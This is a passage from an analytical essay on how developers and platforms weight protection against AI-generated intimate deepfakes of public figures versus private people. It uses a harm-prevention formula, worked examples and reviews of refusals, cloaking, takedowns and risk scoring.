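Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, found a similar imbalance in a larger sample. Of 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, 276 (71%) covered videos of public figures and only one covered intimate images that people make of their peers. None of the 13 widely used test collections includes such images. Raza's keyword search picked up few papers from conferences on security and human-computer interaction, where researchers more often study abuse, but this can hardly explain a gap of 276 to one. The field has in effect given public figures nearly all the weight, though not by deliberate choice. Raza attributes the imbalance partly to publicity, since one fake video of a head of state makes international news while fakes of private people mostly appear in annual totals. Researchers can also collect and share videos of politicians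 far more easily than intimate images of private people.

Developers' own documents treat victims more equally. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for an image generator, warns that greater realism could allow more convincing fakes of "real people", including sexual ones. It treats real people as a single class, so on paper private people get the same protection as famous ones. OpenAI checks the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. Its published results don't show how well these checks protect either group, because all sexual content is in one category and compromising depictions of real people are in another, called "Other", alongside religious figures and attempts to trick the safeguards. The company's framework for the most severe risks covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, while sexual fakes fall under the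 ordinary usage rules.

### Threat models that start from the victim

Security specialists usually ask how somebody could break a system, an approach that suits a bank's website better than it suits image-based abuse. When a man uses a nudify site to make a fake nude image of a colleague, the site is working as its operator intended. The man is a paying customer, and his victim has never used the site.

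Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, describe how security specialists who think only of strangers overlook intimate partners. They cite a review of 40 security analyses of smart homes, in which the analysts had anticipated 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat but almost never a domestic abuser. A partner needs hardly any technical skill, because he knows the answers to a woman's security questions, can often pick up her phone, and may have power over her.

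Julia Slupska and Leonie Tanczer therefore built a threat model around partner abuse that includes such unsophisticated methods. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) adapts it for people who depend on connected medical devices. Its category for exposing information covers posting intimate images without consent or threatening to do so. Fakes fit this category badly because they reveal nothing that was private, and a man who makes them for his own use doesn't post them or threaten anyone. A model of partner abuse would need a separate entry for making a fake image.

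Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, extend the approach well beyond partners. They reviewed 85 papers on groups who face unusual danger online, from refugees to journalists, and identified ten circumstances that raise the danger. Two of these, prominence and a personal relationship with the attacker, also matter for AI-generated intimate imagery. Others include stigma, a shortage of money or time, and dependence on someone else for help.

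Warford and colleagues found that attackers driven by a social prejudice tend to go after anyone in the group they are prejudiced against, while prominence and personal relationships draw attackers to particular people. These factors can combine, so well-known transgender activists face attacks aimed at them individually as well as the hostility many transgender people face. People who are short of money or time cope worse with whatever else threatens them. A barrister and a cleaner with the same vindictive former partner may therefore be equally likely to become victims of fake images, but the cleaner may be less able to deal with them.

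Warford and colleagues recorded whether any study had reported a circumstance for a group, but not how much that circumstance raised the risk. Most of the research came from Western countries, especially the United States. A developer can use their list to check whether a threat model leaves anyone out, but needs figures on risk to choose between two measures that protect different people.

### A formula for the weights

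To compare measures, the developer has to estimate how much harm each would prevent. For any one group of people, the estimate is a product of four inputs:

harm prevented = number of people × chance of being targeted × share stopped × harm per victim

The chance of being targeted needs a stated period, such as a year. The share stopped is the proportion of abuse that the measure prevents, and harm per victim is an average. If a measure protects several groups, the developer adds together the results for each group.

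| Input | What researchers know | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Official counts of pupils, adults and members of parliament | Where "public figure" begins, since one audit drew the line at 10,000 followers and one deepfake site at 100,000 or more |
| Chance of being targeted | Audits link 7% to 17% of women in several parliaments to abusive sites, and surveys of adults find that 2% to 7% report abuse | The yearly rate, and the number of victims who never find out |
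| Share stopped | Developers' tests of their own tools | The share of all abuse, once some offenders have moved to other tools |
| Harm per victim | Women report worse effects than men | Any common scale on which to compare a minister with a schoolgirl |

Developers publish the share of unsafe requests their safeguards stop to several digits, but the tests may be too small to support that precision. When OpenAI deliberately tried to make its Images 2.5 model break its rules, 0.52% of the sexual prompts still produced an unsafe picture. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 193 prompts. If that was the number, only one prompt produced an unsafe picture, and the true rate could be almost 3%.

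The measured failure rate of safeguards also depends on which images are counted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, reports that 99.1% of 3,112 test images either followed the rules or were caught by safeguards. Only 685 of those images broke the rules, and the safeguards missed 27 of them, or 3.9%. In a mode where the model reasons before it draws, the safeguards missed 12.5% of rule-breaking images. These figures combine violence, hate and every other category, so the rate for sexual pictures of real people could be higher or lower.

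Even a perfect block in one tool would prevent only part of the abuse, because offenders can go elsewhere:

share of all abuse stopped = share attempted with the tool × share blocked × share of blocked offenders who give up

If a tool receives 10% of all attempts and blocks 99% of them, and half of the blocked offenders give up, the block prevents about 5% of the abuse. Nobody has measured what share of blocked offenders give up, though that share may matter more than anything else in the calculation.

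### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 public figures, each with a 60% chance of becoming a victim, and 1,000,000 private people, each with a 1% chance. Without any safeguard, 600 public figures and 10,000 private people become victims. A developer can choose between a filter that recognises public figures and stops 80% of the abuse targeting them, and a rule against sexualising any real person, which stops only 30% of the abuse across both groups.

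| Measure | Public figures spared | Private people spared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for public figures | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Rule for every real person | 180 | 3,000 | 3,180 |

The rule for everyone spares more than six times as many people, although it works less than half as well for each public figure. To find out how much more a public figure's harm must count before the filter does equally well, call that ratio *h*:

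480*h* = 180*h* + 3,000, so *h* = 10

Harm to a public figure may deserve more weight because a fake of a politician reaches more viewers and can discourage other women from standing for office. But a private victim usually has no staff or lawyer, and she is more likely to share a classroom or office with the person who made the picture. Nobody has measured these harms on a common scale, so a ratio of ten is a guess. It would need strong evidence, especially as an average over a thousand people.

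The result depends heavily on the 1% chance assumed for a private person. If that chance were 0.1%, both measures would spare 480 people. If it were 3%, the rule for everyone would spare 9,180, and the filter would be better only if harm to a public figure counted more than 30 times as much. The surveys of adults suggest more than 1%, but they cover all the years since respondents turned 18. The 60% chance assumed for public figures is generous. If it were 16%, about the share of congresswomen whom the American Sunlight Project found on deepfake sites, and a private person's chance were still 1%, harm to a public figure would have to count about 38 times as much for the filter to be better.

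A weak rule that covers everyone can match a strong filter. With the original numbers, the rule would spare 480 people, as many as the filter, by stopping only 4.5% of the abuse. The rule also still spares more people than the filter when offenders move to other tools, provided that both measures apply in the same tool and lose the same proportion of their effect. With the 10% and 50% from the previous calculation, the filter spares about 24 people and the rule 159.

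The formula does overstate how much filters protect very famous people, because it counts every stopped attempt as a victim spared. That is nearly right for a private person, who seldom has more than one abuser. But if an average of ten people would make fakes of a certain actress, stopping 80% of their attempts leaves an average of two who succeed, and by the threshold model used earlier she still has an 86% chance of becoming a victim. The filter still helps her, because she has fewer fakes of herself to deal with.

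### The prevention paradox

In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, older mothers were far more likely than younger ones to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but mothers under 30 had about half of all affected babies because they had so many more children.

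Rose compared finding and treating the people at highest risk with lowering everybody's risk a little. Lowering everybody's risk can prevent more disease, but it leads to what he called the prevention paradox: a measure can do a great deal for a population and very little for each person in it. In the invented example, the rule for everyone lowers a private person's risk from 1% to 0.7%, which spares three of every 1,000 private people. The filter cuts a public figure's risk from 60% to 12%.

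The paradox may help explain why companies protected celebrities first. An actress has strong reasons to complain publicly, and journalists will listen. Private people would gain more in total from protection, but hardly any of them has enough at stake to campaign for it before the abuse happens.

Rose thought the paradox made people reluctant to change their habits for the sake of prevention. That reluctance matters less when a developer changes a tool, because the people it protects don't have to do anything, but it matters a great deal for advice to post fewer photographs. If taking down all their pictures lowered people's risk from 1% to 0.9%, a thousand people would have to do so to spare one person.

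Universal rules also block some harmless requests, which the formula leaves out. A tool may refuse a shop that sells swimwear, an artist, or a woman who wants to edit her own beach photograph. Whether a sexual picture is abuse depends on consent, as the *Position* paper emphasises, and no software can detect consent from a picture. A full comparison would subtract the harm of wrongly blocked requests from the harm prevented, but neither of OpenAI's system cards gives a rate for such mistakes. Rules against tools whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs would block almost no harmless requests.

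### Whom each measure reaches

| Measure | Whom it can protect | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Anyone whose picture an offender gives to that tool | The developer | Offenders can use another tool |
| Action against tools | Everyone the tool's customers might have chosen | App stores, hosts, payment firms and regulators | Tools reappear elsewhere |
| Image cloaking | People whose photographs get treatment before posting | The person who posts the photograph, or the platform | Fails against ordinary editing |
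| Hash-matching | Victims whose image is already in a database | Usually the victim, then platforms | Doesn't recognise a new fake |
| Fast removal | Victims who know about the image | The victim, then the platform | Comes after people have seen it |
| School procedures | Pupils, including those who post nothing | Staff | Depends on each school |
| Advice to post less | People who follow it | Potential victims | One photograph is enough for a fake |

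Refusals protect people most evenly when the rule doesn't depend on who is in the picture or who is asking. The German broadcaster DW reported that X's January limits on Grok's image editing applied to all users, including those who paid. But X blocked the generation of new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where the law forbids them, so a victim's protection depended on where the offender lived.

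OpenAI took a different approach with its video generator Sora, which let users upload pictures of people only after declaring that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. This requirement covers private and famous people alike. It may deter a man who planned to make a joke video and would have to lie first, but it won't stop an offender who is willing to lie.

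Action against tools can protect as many people as refusal, including those whom offenders would target with software that never refuses. A few companies could do much of this work. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. They also cite a count of 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with more than 705 million downloads in total. Both companies removed dozens of apps after the press reported this. MrDeepFakes closed permanently when a company withdrew an essential service. But of the 63 American state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five clearly apply to technology companies. Most apply to the individuals who make, request or share the images.

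Some of the abuse will move elsewhere when a site restricts it. When one model-sharing site banned models of real people in 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another. Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 35,000 models of identifiable people on two such sites, so the ban may have taken many out of circulation. But the two figures come from different searches, so the comparison is rough, and people who had already downloaded a model kept it.

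### Image cloaking

Image cloaking changes a photograph in ways people can hardly see, to make AI editing tools fail on it. It is attractive because it could work before any abuse happens and without the toolmaker's cooperation. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) ran the first test of whether cloaking prevents nudification. To avoid harming anyone, they generated pictures of 648 clothed adults who don't exist, half women and half men, and applied four published cloaking methods. They tried to nudify the pictures and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means the output contained no nudity.

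An editing tool repaints only a chosen area of a picture, and cloaking works best when the defender has guessed that area correctly. With an exact guess, one method scored 0.951, compared with 0.489 for unprotected pictures, while the other three methods did much worse. But defenders don't know in advance which area an offender will choose, and ordinary software adjusts it automatically. The best method still scored 0.739 after a small adjustment, compared with 0.146 without protection, but only 0.283 after the largest adjustment tested.

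These scores measure how much nudity remained on average, so nobody can use them in the formula as the share of attempts stopped. The test also favoured the defenders, because Qiwei and colleagues attacked the pictures with the older image model that the cloaking methods were designed to resist. For now, a threat model should give cloaking almost no weight.

Even if cloaking worked, it couldn't protect photographs that are already online or ones that a friend or employer posts without cloaking them. A platform could solve part of this problem by cloaking every photograph at upload, which would also protect users who don't take the precaution themselves.

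### Schools and advice

School procedures can protect every pupil, including a girl who has never had a social media account, without anyone deciding who is most at risk. Schools are also where many offenders are. Raza notes that when a wave of abuse affected more than 500 South Korean schools in August 2024, over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. The effect of school procedures on the number of victims is unknown.

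Advice to post less protects only those who follow it, and many people at high risk already post less. In most of the groups that Warford and colleagues reviewed, people protected themselves by saying less online, deleting accounts or giving up a technology. Warford and colleagues called it a troubling signal for designers that people so often felt safer staying away. Schools in Australia and South Korea have let pupils remove their photographs from the yearbook because of fears about fakes. Those pupils are left out of the yearbook, and classmates can still photograph them at school.

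### Protection for everyone and extra help for some

The numbers are a reason to put protection for everyone first. This covers people who don't know they are at risk, and nobody has to decide who counts as a public figure. It also makes sense since offenders often choose someone over a grudge, an attraction or a joke that no outsider could have foreseen. Once a developer has built a refusal that applies no matter who is depicted, extending it to another million people takes almost no extra work.

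A rule that treats everyone alike can work badly for some people. Warford and colleagues describe women in South Asia whose families expect them to share their phones. If a platform sends its reply to a removal request to such a phone, a woman's husband or brother may read it first. A man who abuses his partner may know her password and can withdraw her request. Someone who reads the platform's language poorly, or who works two jobs, may never finish the form. The removal process then stops a smaller share of the abuse against people who are likely to suffer more harm from it.

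Designers can remove many of these obstacles for everybody at once, for example by letting a friend or a helpline file the request. Warford and colleagues argue that designing for people at high risk tends to improve safety for other users too. Some help has to be reserved for people at high risk because it takes staff time. Weekly searches for new fakes of a person would be wasteful for a million private people but sensible for a few hundred members of parliament. Women who have fled a violent partner may need somebody to check their phones as well as a form for reporting pictures.

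Safeguards don't require anyone to predict which individual will be targeted. A parliament can offer every member searches for abusive images of them, and a refuge can help everyone who arrives. Previous victims are also at high risk, and a helpline can ask those who have come forward whether they want it to stay in touch. This directs support more precisely than most predictions would.

### The danger of scoring individuals

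It would be inefficient for a platform to instead score each user's risk from her age, followers, photographs and contacts and give the most protection to those with the highest scores, because any one person's chance of abuse is low. In the example, 10,000 of the 1,000,000 private people become victims. Suppose that a platform flags the 100,000 people with the highest scores and that this group contains 30% of the victims, which would be a good result for such a system. Of the people flagged, 3,000 become victims and 97,000 don't. The other 7,000 victims get no extra protection.

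The known predictors are probably too weak to do even that well. After adjustment for other factors, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents in the 2019 survey had 1.6 times the odds of abuse that heterosexual respondents had. If the risk for heterosexual respondents were 1%, theirs would be about 1.6%. A risk score based on surveys would also partly measure awareness of the abuse.

To calculate the scores, the platform would need to know or guess who is gay, who is disabled, who has just left a partner and who is well known in a small town. Warford and colleagues describe attackers who threaten to reveal such facts, for instance that someone is transgender. A list of vulnerable users would be valuable to an extortionist who obtained it. Being on the list could also harm a user without any leak, if a school or employer came to see a high-scoring girl as a source of trouble.

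Protective monitoring can also turn into control. Levy and Schneier describe the line between watching and watching over as blurry, because a parent or partner may have both caring and controlling motives. A father who learns that his daughter has a high score may demand her passwords or make her close her accounts. If the warning goes to an abusive partner, it gives him a new reason to read his partner's messages.

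Scores would also make it easier for a company to pass its responsibility to the people at risk. It could warn a woman that she is likely to be targeted and claim to have done its part, even though it has left the tool unchanged and she can do little about the photographs already online. X has already shifted some responsibility to users without scoring them. After the Grok scandal, it added a switch that lets users block Grok from editing pictures they upload. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* explains that the switch only stops people from requesting an edit by tagging Grok in a reply, and that plenty of other ways remain. The switch also doesn't help a woman whose picture somebody else posted, or who doesn't know she has to turn it on.
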